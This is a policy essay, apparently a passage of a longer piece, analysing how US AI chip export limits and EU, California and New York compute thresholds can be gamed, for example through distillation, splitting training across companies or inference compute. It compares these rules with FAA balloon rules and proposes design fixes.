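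Ten thousand chips can also work together on the same model, whereas an aircraft that hits one balloon package may well miss the next. The hazard from chips therefore depends mostly on how much computing power a buyer assembles. The chip limits don't measure that total and only make it more expensive to reach with exempt chips.

The chip rule is harder to game in one respect, because a designer can lower a chip's density only by paying for more silicon or giving up performance. A balloonist can lower the density of a steel bar by putting it in a cardboard box, which costs almost nothing.

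### The H20

Nvidia gave up performance in its next chip for China, the H20. Its processor is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, but performs only 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. At that density, a chip scoring 2,400 would have required advance notice. The H20 scores 1.3% less, and its density is below the 3.2 that would have required notice at its lower score.

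Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 as specially designed to meet the US limits. Whether that design gamed the rule depends on how the chip is used. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power, so a developer training a model would need six or seven times as many chips to do the same amount of arithmetic in the same time. For training, the design reduced the hazard the rule targeted, so it was mostly compliance.

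The H20 is much better at running a finished model. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the main version of the H100. Neither the performance nor the density limit covers memory speed, so Nvidia could keep it high.

When the bureau wrote the 2023 rule, it was mainly concerned with training. Reasoning models then made it much more useful to run a model for a long time on a single problem, and their training also involves generating a great deal of text. As a result, the H20, which Nvidia had designed around the rule's limits, became more valuable for advanced AI without any change to the chip, and the limits became a worse measure of that value.

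The government responded in April 2025 by halting exports of the H20. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence for the chip and for any other that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The new requirement brought back link bandwidth as a criterion, which the bureau had dropped in 2023 after Nvidia designed around it. Three months later, according to Becher, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

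### Licences for faster chips

Since then the licensing policy has changed more than the thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing power but has faster memory. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 still needs a licence because its score is far above the 4,800 threshold, but the government has become willing to grant one.

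The new policy also takes some account of totals. The regulations as of August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require exporters to add up the total processing performance of every chip in an item. The sum gives officials a better idea of how much computing power they are approving than one chip's score does.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the scale of the approvals public in November 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's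 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of firms that it says have links to the Chinese military, and sales to such firms are the hazard the original rule was meant to reduce.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If those sources are right, the outcome depended heavily on the judgement of a few officials, since a threshold can force a seller to ask permission but can't determine whether it is granted.

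In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that, despite the approvals, only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The sales faced scrutiny in Beijing as well as Washington (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

A limited number of H200s reached China in August under import licences that the country was granting case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The committee's figure for Tencent is 150,000.

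A company can also rent time on chips in another country instead of importing them. The bureau knew in 2023 that Chinese companies were operating data centres abroad with restricted chips, and it began requiring licences for sales to their foreign subsidiaries. CSET pointed out at the time that these companies could still rent the chips from cloud providers based elsewhere, including American ones.

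The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this three years later with a new rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

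The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt. The new conditions concern who uses a chip and where, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by redesigning the chip.

### The effect on Chinese developers

The clearest evidence about the first rule comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported training V3, the basis for its R1-Zero reasoning model, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The chip's reduced links did not prevent DeepSeek from building one of the strongest models of its time, which supports the bureau's judgement that the H800 was nearly as good for training as the chip it replaced.

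People have drawn opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's success. Some think export controls don't work, because Chinese engineers can get good results from restricted hardware. Others think the controls had barely begun to work, because the H800 was a powerful chip and was exempt until late 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the second view some support when he said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

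After the 2023 revision, CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on stockpiles and less advanced chips and to look harder for domestic alternatives. It also expected their cloud businesses to lose ground to American competitors. CSET considered it an open question whether any of this would slow China's military use of AI.

The search for alternatives is now central to the disagreement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed China to develop its own chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument, but James also judged in August 2026 that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market.

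Sellers applied for licences covering 3.4 million chips, which suggests that demand for American hardware was still large, although they may have asked for more than they expected to deliver. The low deliveries don't show that Chinese developers wanted few chips, because China was restricting imports at the same time. Measuring the effect of the US limits alone would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if neither government had restricted the trade.

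## How a model can stay under a compute threshold and remain as capable

An inspector can weigh a balloon payload, and a chip's data sheet lists its speed. But nobody can tell from a finished AI model how many operations were used to train it, so the developer has to reconstruct the number from its own records. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for doing this, and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run.

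A developer can get under a compute threshold by having some of the work done where the law doesn't count it, without training a weaker model or inventing a more efficient method. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, examines several ways this could happen, four of which Ansari lists in *Beyond Training* (2026): fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more computation each time the model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also discusses distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

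### What goes into the count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the most detailed rules for counting compute. A provider should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission lists several exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

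The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the compute count to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same wording.

| Computation used for | EU guidelines | California and New York |
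|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model produces) | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Excluded | Not mentioned |
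| Training reward models | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Excluded if only people learn from them | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned |

A court could decide that private synthetic data belongs in the compute count even though neither state law mentions it, because both laws specify what the count must include without specifying what it may leave out. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

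If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. It doesn't count the compute for a failed experiment if the only benefit is what the staff learned. An abandoned training run would presumably be exempt too, if the developer reuses none of its weights or data.

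Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training a reward model can take a lot of computation, and none of it counts toward the EU threshold for the model it helps to train.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a much broader count that includes all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, even on discarded branches. It would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that a developer never has to choose between running a safety test and staying under a threshold. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check.

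### One model, two developers

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it for anyone to download. A second, unconnected company trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither company used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Under California's SB 53, the model is a frontier model because its compute count includes the original run, which brings the total above 10^26. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass that threshold. The second company used only 2 × 10^25, and the first company's own model never passed it. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on the model or report its safety incidents.

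The definition of a frontier developer also refers back to the passage that includes the original run, so a court could attribute the whole total to the second company. The words "the person has used" make that reading harder to defend.

Under the EU's rules, the first company's model is over the 10^25 threshold, so the company presumably has to meet the duties for systemic risk. The second company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, and the second company used only 2 × 10^25, so it does not become the provider.

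If the second company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification then uses six times the limit.

| Who and where | Compute compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First company, California | 9 × 10^25 against 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |
| Second company, California, counting only its own work | 2 × 10^25 against 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |
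| Second company, California, counting the original run | 1.1 × 10^26 against 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| First company, EU | 9 × 10^25 against 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |
| Second company, EU, original figure known | 2 × 10^25 against 3 × 10^25 | Not the provider |
| Second company, EU, original figure unknown | 2 × 10^25 against 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

New York's law would give the same results as California's for these two companies. But it defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so if the companies had planned the work together, the state could add up their compute and treat them as one frontier developer.

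A threshold passes the cheapest-path test if the cheapest way to get under it also lowers the hazard. A threshold that counts only each developer's own training compute fails, because a developer can start from someone else's model, save most of the cost of training, and end up with a model as capable as if one company had done all the training. A threshold that also counts the original training run passes, because the only way to lower the total is to do less training at some stage.

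The EU's one-third test is an aggregation rule with a wide exemption, because the Commission wanted to avoid regulating everyone who fine-tunes a model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications so far are large enough to meet the test. It chose a relative limit because the compute needed for a given modification rises with the size of the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only 3% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

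The one-third limit leaves room for a lot of training. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero so much better at mathematics took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If an outside company had done the same training on a downloaded model, it would have stayed under the limit. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because it says its test is only indicative and that what matters is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

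Modifications by several companies can also add up. If three unconnected companies each add 2 × 10^25 FLOP in turn to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the total reaches 1.5 × 10^26. Each addition is less than a third of the compute already used, and the EU's test doesn't combine them.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). Training the teacher might take an enormous amount of computation, but training the student takes far less, so the size of the student's own training run is a poor guide to its abilities. The student's compute total depends heavily on what is counted, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples writes 10 trillion tokens of private text, and its developer trains a 100-billion-parameter student on them.

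| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Writing the text | 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

All the steps together use about 1.46 × 10^26 operations. The EU counts the first two steps, or 2.6 × 10^25, which is still over its threshold. The first step is the only one that California's law clearly requires developers to count, and it is about a sixteenth of that law's threshold.

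A developer may give up little capability by distilling a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, so this isn't evidence that a modern student would keep 97% of a dangerous ability such as finding software flaws. But students can clearly be much more capable than their own training compute suggests, so a rule that ignores the teacher gives developers an easy way to stay under the threshold.

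SB 53 partly covers a company that trains both the teacher model and the student model. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. But the duties to publish reports and disclose incidents concern frontier models, and the student isn't one. A company that distills another developer's model may not be a frontier developer.

Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a similar possibility in Europe, where a company might keep the teacher off the EU market and sell only the student there. Harned adds that this might not work, because EU regulators can also classify a model by its capabilities. Another obstacle is that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it supplies to others. A teacher might qualify,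 though the Commission says such cases need individual assessment.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, as JD Supra explains. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this clause when they brought the law into line with California's. According to Casper and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines also included teacher models in the compute count, but the final version excludes them without explanation.

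A reasonable objection to adding the teacher's full compute to every student's total is that one teacher can train many students, including tiny ones that run on a phone, and each would have a total above 10^26 operations. New York's original clause dealt with this by requiring a minimum cost, much as the balloon rule ignores density in packages of four pounds or less.

### Dividing the work

Splitting one training run into stages doesn't lower the compute count under EU or California rules if the same developer does all the work. The EU treats everything after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model, including work that someone else does on the provider's behalf. California adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

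The Commission also counts the training behind any weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point. Two models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each are under the EU's threshold, but the merged model counts as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. The same rule applies when a developer expands a small model into a larger one.

It is less clear how compute thresholds apply when a developer combines whole models without merging their weights. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, exchanged text and together scored higher than GPT-4o on a test of answer quality. The Commission's merging rule applies to weights, so it doesn't obviously cover models that only exchange text. If a balloon carried six packages, the 12-pound limit would apply to their combined weight.

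Dividing work between legal entities may take little more than paperwork, and it doesn't change the model. SB 53 adds affiliates together for the revenue test but has no such rule for compute. Read literally, it could allow two subsidiaries of one company, each doing part of the training, to count separately. A court might well reject that reading, given the instruction to interpret the law liberally. This is much less of a problem in New York, because its law refers to persons acting in concert.

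Casper and colleagues would count all the legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They would generally leave freely available models and data out of the compute count, since anyone can use them. But they suggest an exception for anything the developer released within about six months before starting work, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

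### Moving computation from training to use

None of these aggregation rules covers computation after training. Ansari reviewed the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none counted it. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability which normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. The actual reduction varies by task, and for some tasks no number of extra attempts may be enough.

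A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by training a smaller model and using more compute for each answer. This saves money on training once but makes every answer more expensive, so it is cheap for a few difficult questions and expensive for a product with millions of users. A company with many customers would usually do better to train the larger model, so this way of avoiding the threshold saves money mainly for models that a few people use intensively.

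*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any compute-based measure should include the computation used to run a model. Such a measure would be hard to turn into a threshold for models, since the amount depends on each user and nobody knows it before release. Ansari looks instead at controls on use, such as monitoring by cloud companies. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 controls, but none of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

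### Whether this is only progress

Heim and Koessler consider a training compute threshold difficult to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute normally gets a less capable model. Better methods can achieve the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler call this "natural progress rather than active circumvention".

One way to test that reply is to add up all the operations behind a model, whoever performed them. If a better method has lowered the total, Heim and Koessler are right, and the problem is drift. If the total is the same, some of the work has only moved to where the threshold doesn't count it. In the distillation example, the student's training is 4% of all the computation behind it. In the example with two developers, the total is over 10^26, but each developer's share is under it.

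The reply still holds for much of what has happened since 2024. Anthropic says it trains more efficiently than most competitors, and to the extent that this explains why most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, it is progress. The reply is weaker as a defence of thresholds, because it assumes that the training method is fixed and the developer starts from scratch. Distillation is now standard practice, and anyone can download a strong model to build on, so a developer can considerably lower its own compute count without ending up with a much weaker model.

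Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining would widen the gap. It was partly meant to spare many companies from remeasuring every fine-tuned version, which was sensible when later training took little compute. But in the example with two developers, if the second company's 2 × 10^25 FLOP was all reinforcement learning, the proposal would leave it out and count the finished model as 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

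### Suspicion and record

No developer has been shown to have designed a model to fit under a compute threshold. Harned's European company is hypothetical. Casper and colleagues give a real example of narrow accounting, but it concerns a budget rather than a law. They say that DeepSeek's V3 model learned partly from the company's R1 model, but the widely quoted $6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

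The usual ways of keeping a capable model under a compute threshold all have ordinary commercial explanations, although a model just below the threshold would look suspicious. Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI explains that companies do this because small models are faster and cheaper to run. DistilBERT, an earlier distilled model, came out years before any government had a compute threshold. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with a stronger model took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining budget.

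Anthropic's 2026 models are not evidence of threshold avoidance either. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25, which it would have had little reason to do if it had carefully designed the models to stay below 10^26.

The incentive to stay under the threshold is also fairly weak so far. SB 53's duties are mostly paperwork, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small next to the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Few companies would therefore accept a noticeably worse model to escape the law. They might still choose an exempt design if it were as good and no more expensive, and stricter laws would give them more reason to.

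An outsider can't tell from the compute figure alone whether a developer distilled a model to save money or to avoid a law. Proof would have to come from other evidence. DJI, for example, has openly described designing a drone for the 250-gram limit. The equivalent for AI might be an internal document that gives the threshold as a reason for a design, or a training plan that changed after a law passed.

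### Who can check the figure

A provider that expects to pass the EU's threshold must send the Commission its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how it calculated the number. The guidelines call for this before the large pretraining run begins if the provider can already foresee passing the threshold. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 must keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to report it. The Commission is therefore least likely to receive estimates from the developers that might have miscounted.

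California doesn't require developers to include training compute in their public reports on new models, which cover matters such as release dates, languages and intended uses. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. The law requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts in the statement, but the responsible office can require more information, so it could add training compute without a new law.

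Cloud companies are the most promising outside check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much computation each customer uses. This total is an upper limit on any single training run on that company's chips, so a customer that has used 8 × 10^25 FLOP altogether can't have trained a model there with more than 10^26. A total of 3 × 10^26 could be one large run or many small ones, and the provider would need to know more about the work to tell which.

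The method misses some ways of getting around the threshold. A customer can split its work between cloud companies, each of which sees only its own part, and a developer with its own data centres has no outside provider. The records also don't show how much compute went into a downloaded model or someone else's teacher model.

Even complete hardware records may not match the legal count. To save memory, developers often have chips repeat some calculations instead of storing the results, and the EU leaves these repeats out of its count. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A cloud company could then correctly record 1.2 × 10^26 operations for a run with a legal count of 9 × 10^25.

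The bit length of the numbers used in training also affects compute estimates. Under the export rule for chips, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, but the EU counts all operations equally. Many chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who wrongly assumed 16-bit training could report half the true number of operations.

Outside researchers have even less information. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies don't always disclose their exact training compute or even track it, and Epoch AI describes some of its own estimates as speculative. The true figures are mostly secret, so the size of the typical error is hard to know, but the formulas show how errors can multiply. If an outsider's guesses for a model's parameters and its training tokens could each be wrong by a factor of two, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of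 four. With a central estimate of 5 × 10^25, the true figure could then be anywhere from 1.25 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold.

The Commission's estimate of 10^23 FLOP for an image generator shows the same problem on a smaller scale, because the Commission had to assume that the chips ran at half their top speed. If they ran at 30%, the same records would give 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold for general-purpose models.

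Casper and colleagues would require developers to list each activity separately, with its compute and the reasoning behind any estimate or exemption. They also want a separate threshold for cost, partly as a check on the compute figure. A company that buys outputs from someone else's model may not know how many operations they took, but it will have an invoice showing what it paid. California's Department of Technology must consider outside verification in its yearly review of the law's definitions.

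## Which features of the balloon rule would improve a compute rule

A developer can avoid California's SB 53 by keeping its training compute within one limit, while a balloon operator has to stay within four limits, add up the weight of the packages, and still avoid creating a hazard. Copying these features of the balloon rule would make a compute rule harder to game, but most of them would also make it cover more harmless models.

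### Several triggers, any one of which is enough

A balloon is regulated if it exceeds any one of the four limits. An AI law could similarly cover any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, scored above a set level on a capability test such as finding software flaws, or had more than a set number of users. The law could then cover a small model distilled from a large one if it scored high enough on the test.

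Suppose that each trigger alone misses 30% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, so that escaping one trigger makes a model no more likely to escape another, the share that escapes all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Using several triggers also catches more harmless models. If each of the three catches 5% of them, again independently, together they catch 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3%.

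| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 30% | 5% |
| Any of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| All of three | 65.7% | 0.01% |

With 20 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones, a single trigger catches 14 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones. The any-of rule catches 19 or 20 dangerous models and 143 harmless ones, or about 17 more harmless models for each additional dangerous one. Covering that many more harmless models would be hard to justify if every covered model needed a licence, but it is much more reasonable if the first duty is only to report and test the model.

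The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose that 20% of dangerous models are of a kind that all three triggers miss. For each trigger still to miss 30% overall, it must miss an eighth of the rest, and the share that escapes all three becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^3 ≈ 0.202, or about 20%.

Adding two triggers then cuts the misses only from 30% to 20%. A small company could easily produce a model that all three triggers miss by distilling a larger one, running no safety tests, and releasing the result as a free download. The model would have low compute, no test score, and an unknown number of users, because developers of open models often can't track who uses them, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out. But anyone can download and test an open model, so if the regulator could run the tests itself, the capability trigger would be less likely to miss the same models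 as the other two.

The three measures also become available at different times, with compute known before training and the number of users only after release. The California report warns that a duty is hard to impose if the developer should have met it before learning that the rule applied. If a model turns out to be popular, the company can't go back and change how it handled the training data. So each trigger needs duties that suit its timing. Passing the compute threshold could require notice and testing, a high score could require safeguards before release, and a large number of users could require monitoring for incidents.

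### A second measure for the middle band

Density matters only for balloon packages between four and six pounds. A compute rule could have a similar band:

- above 10^26 FLOP, the law covers every model
- from 10^25 to 10^26, it covers a model that also exceeds a second limit
- below 10^25, it covers none.

Capability, as measured by a test, would be a better counterpart to density than capability divided by compute, the more literal equivalent. If one model took a tenth of the compute of an equally capable one, it would be easier for others to reproduce, but both could do the same harm. A test could separate two models that took the same compute but differ in how much of it went to reasoning training.

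The band would limit how many models need testing. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 24 above 10^26, which leaves roughly 50 in between, including older ones.

Another possible second measure is whether the model learned from the outputs of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer knows this before training starts, without testing the model. President Biden's executive order also took training data into account, setting a much lower compute limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

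The weakness of this design is its lower edge. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be exempt however well it scored, just as the 3.9-pound steel bar is exempt under the balloon rule. More capable models would also become exempt over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling their training compute would. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, or about 30 months, after which a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 FLOP and drop out of the band.

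The legislature could set the lower edge well below 10^25, because a model in the band would at first only need to be tested. But it would have to keep lowering that edge.

### Adding parts together

AI laws already add later training to the original run, much as the balloon rule adds up the packages on one balloon, but they leave gaps, mostly when several companies share the work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act repeats one of California's gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives bill combines affiliates' revenue and spending but not their compute, so two subsidiaries might each train part of a model and have their compute counted separately.

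Closing these gaps would be worthwhile, but a law can't count everything that contributed to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer whose covered model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. If the new model counts as covered because of its origin, it is unclear whether the models it later helps to design should count too. They also ask whether compute counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. States might answer such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

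A balloonist adds up only what hangs from one balloon. An AI law could similarly count the computation that produced a model's weights or the text it learned from, but not computation that produced only ideas. Such a law would miss the model with the improved design, but a developer could calculate the total from its own records.

Adding up training compute doesn't help with teams of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. If a team consists of 200 copies of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total is still 10^25 FLOP, because the developer trained the model only once. A capability test could show the difference if the testers ran the whole team.

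### A duty below every threshold

Section 101.7 of the balloon regulation forbids creating a hazard with any balloon, however light. No AI law has a general equivalent, but liability law and the EU's power to designate models each partly serve the same purpose.

Liability law applies to developers of every size. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, so people could presumably still sue for negligence. But a lawsuit normally comes after an injury, and a small company that contributes to a billion-dollar disaster can't pay for it. If courts used training compute to judge whether harm was foreseeable, liability could also be weakest for developers below every threshold, where it is needed most, because they could argue that nobody expects such small models to be dangerous.

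The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reached a similar view of one AI developer's proposal for frontier regulation. It concluded that liability for severe harm would give the proposal's other duties consequences, but is also the hardest part to specify. The proposal stated liability as a single principle, without a workable legal standard.

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk before the model causes harm. But the Commission first has to learn about the model, and the developer doesn't have the duties of the systemic-risk tier until the model is designated. Designation is therefore closer to an additional trigger for those duties than to a backstop like Section 101.7, which binds every balloon operator from the first launch.

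A legislature could write a backstop for AI directly. It might forbid any developer, whatever its size, to release a model that it knows or should know is likely to give substantial help to someone planning a mass killing or a major cyberattack. The words "should know" matter because a duty based only on actual knowledge would reward developers for not testing.

Developers could reasonably object that they wouldn't know in advance what such a duty forbids and that officials could use it arbitrarily. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan for federal regulation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Numerical thresholds are valuable partly because they limit this kind of discretion. Restricting the backstop to severe harms and letting developers appeal to a court would reduce the problem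 but not remove it. Section 101.7 is even vaguer, yet more than 77,000 exempt balloons still fly each year. That suggests a general duty need not stop ordinary activity, although it isn't evidence that the duty prevents accidents.

### A light duty at the first tier

A developer could file a notice before a training run above, say, 10^24 FLOP, similar to the launch notice the FAA's 2025 committee proposed for exempt balloons. The notice would give the expected compute, the completion date and any existing model the developer planned to build on. Naming the existing model would help a regulator notice when two companies' combined compute on a model exceeds the threshold.

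Such a notice would also address a weakness in rules that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Many may conclude that they aren't, and nobody else can tell whether they are right. The California report cites an earlier AI law in New York as a warning of this problem. A developer that expects to stay just below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to report its estimate to the European Commission. If it had to, the Commission could compare the estimate with a cloud company's records.

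People across much of the debate support transparency duties. AEI calls them the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. These duties also make the jump in obligations at the next threshold smaller, so a company that has already filed a notice has less to gain by staying below that threshold.

But a notice is useful only if someone reads it. According to the FAA committee, controllers have written procedures for regulated balloons but none for exempt ones. If every exempt flight needed a notice, the FAA would receive about 210 a day. An AI regulator would receive far fewer, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, or fewer than three a month. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover more models, but probably still a manageable number.

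Small developers might not comply with the requirement, just as many hobbyists seem to break the balloon rules without knowing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests strengthening the incentive to comply by selling the latest AI chips only to companies that take part in the regulatory scheme. This would have little effect on developers that already own enough chips or train on older ones.

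### Why the numbers should not stay fixed

The balloon limits have lasted since 1964, but a compute threshold left unchanged for that long would no longer track capability. With efficiency doubling every nine months, a developer needs only a sixteenth of the compute after three years to get the same capability, so a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^24 to cover the same systems.

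Existing laws and proposals differ in who can make such a change.

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Up or down | No fixed schedule |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from a state department | Up or down | Yearly review from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years |
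| Senate bill of 2025 | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | Up or down | When Congress votes |
| Relative threshold | Nobody, since it follows the largest training run | Up as runs grow | Could be every three months |

The EU's arrangement best suits fast technical change, because the Commission can respond to better algorithms without new legislation. California's yearly review should show when a threshold is out of date, but the legislature still has to act. This problem could be worse in Congress, which would have to approve any new definition under the 2025 Senate bill, according to Biometric Update. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

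The FRONTIER Act requires the official to set thresholds that cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but it lets the official only raise them. This restriction protects developers from a sudden expansion of the law, which is a legitimate aim. A legislature could provide much the same protection by requiring long notice before lowering a threshold. The bill already delays every change by at least 180 days.

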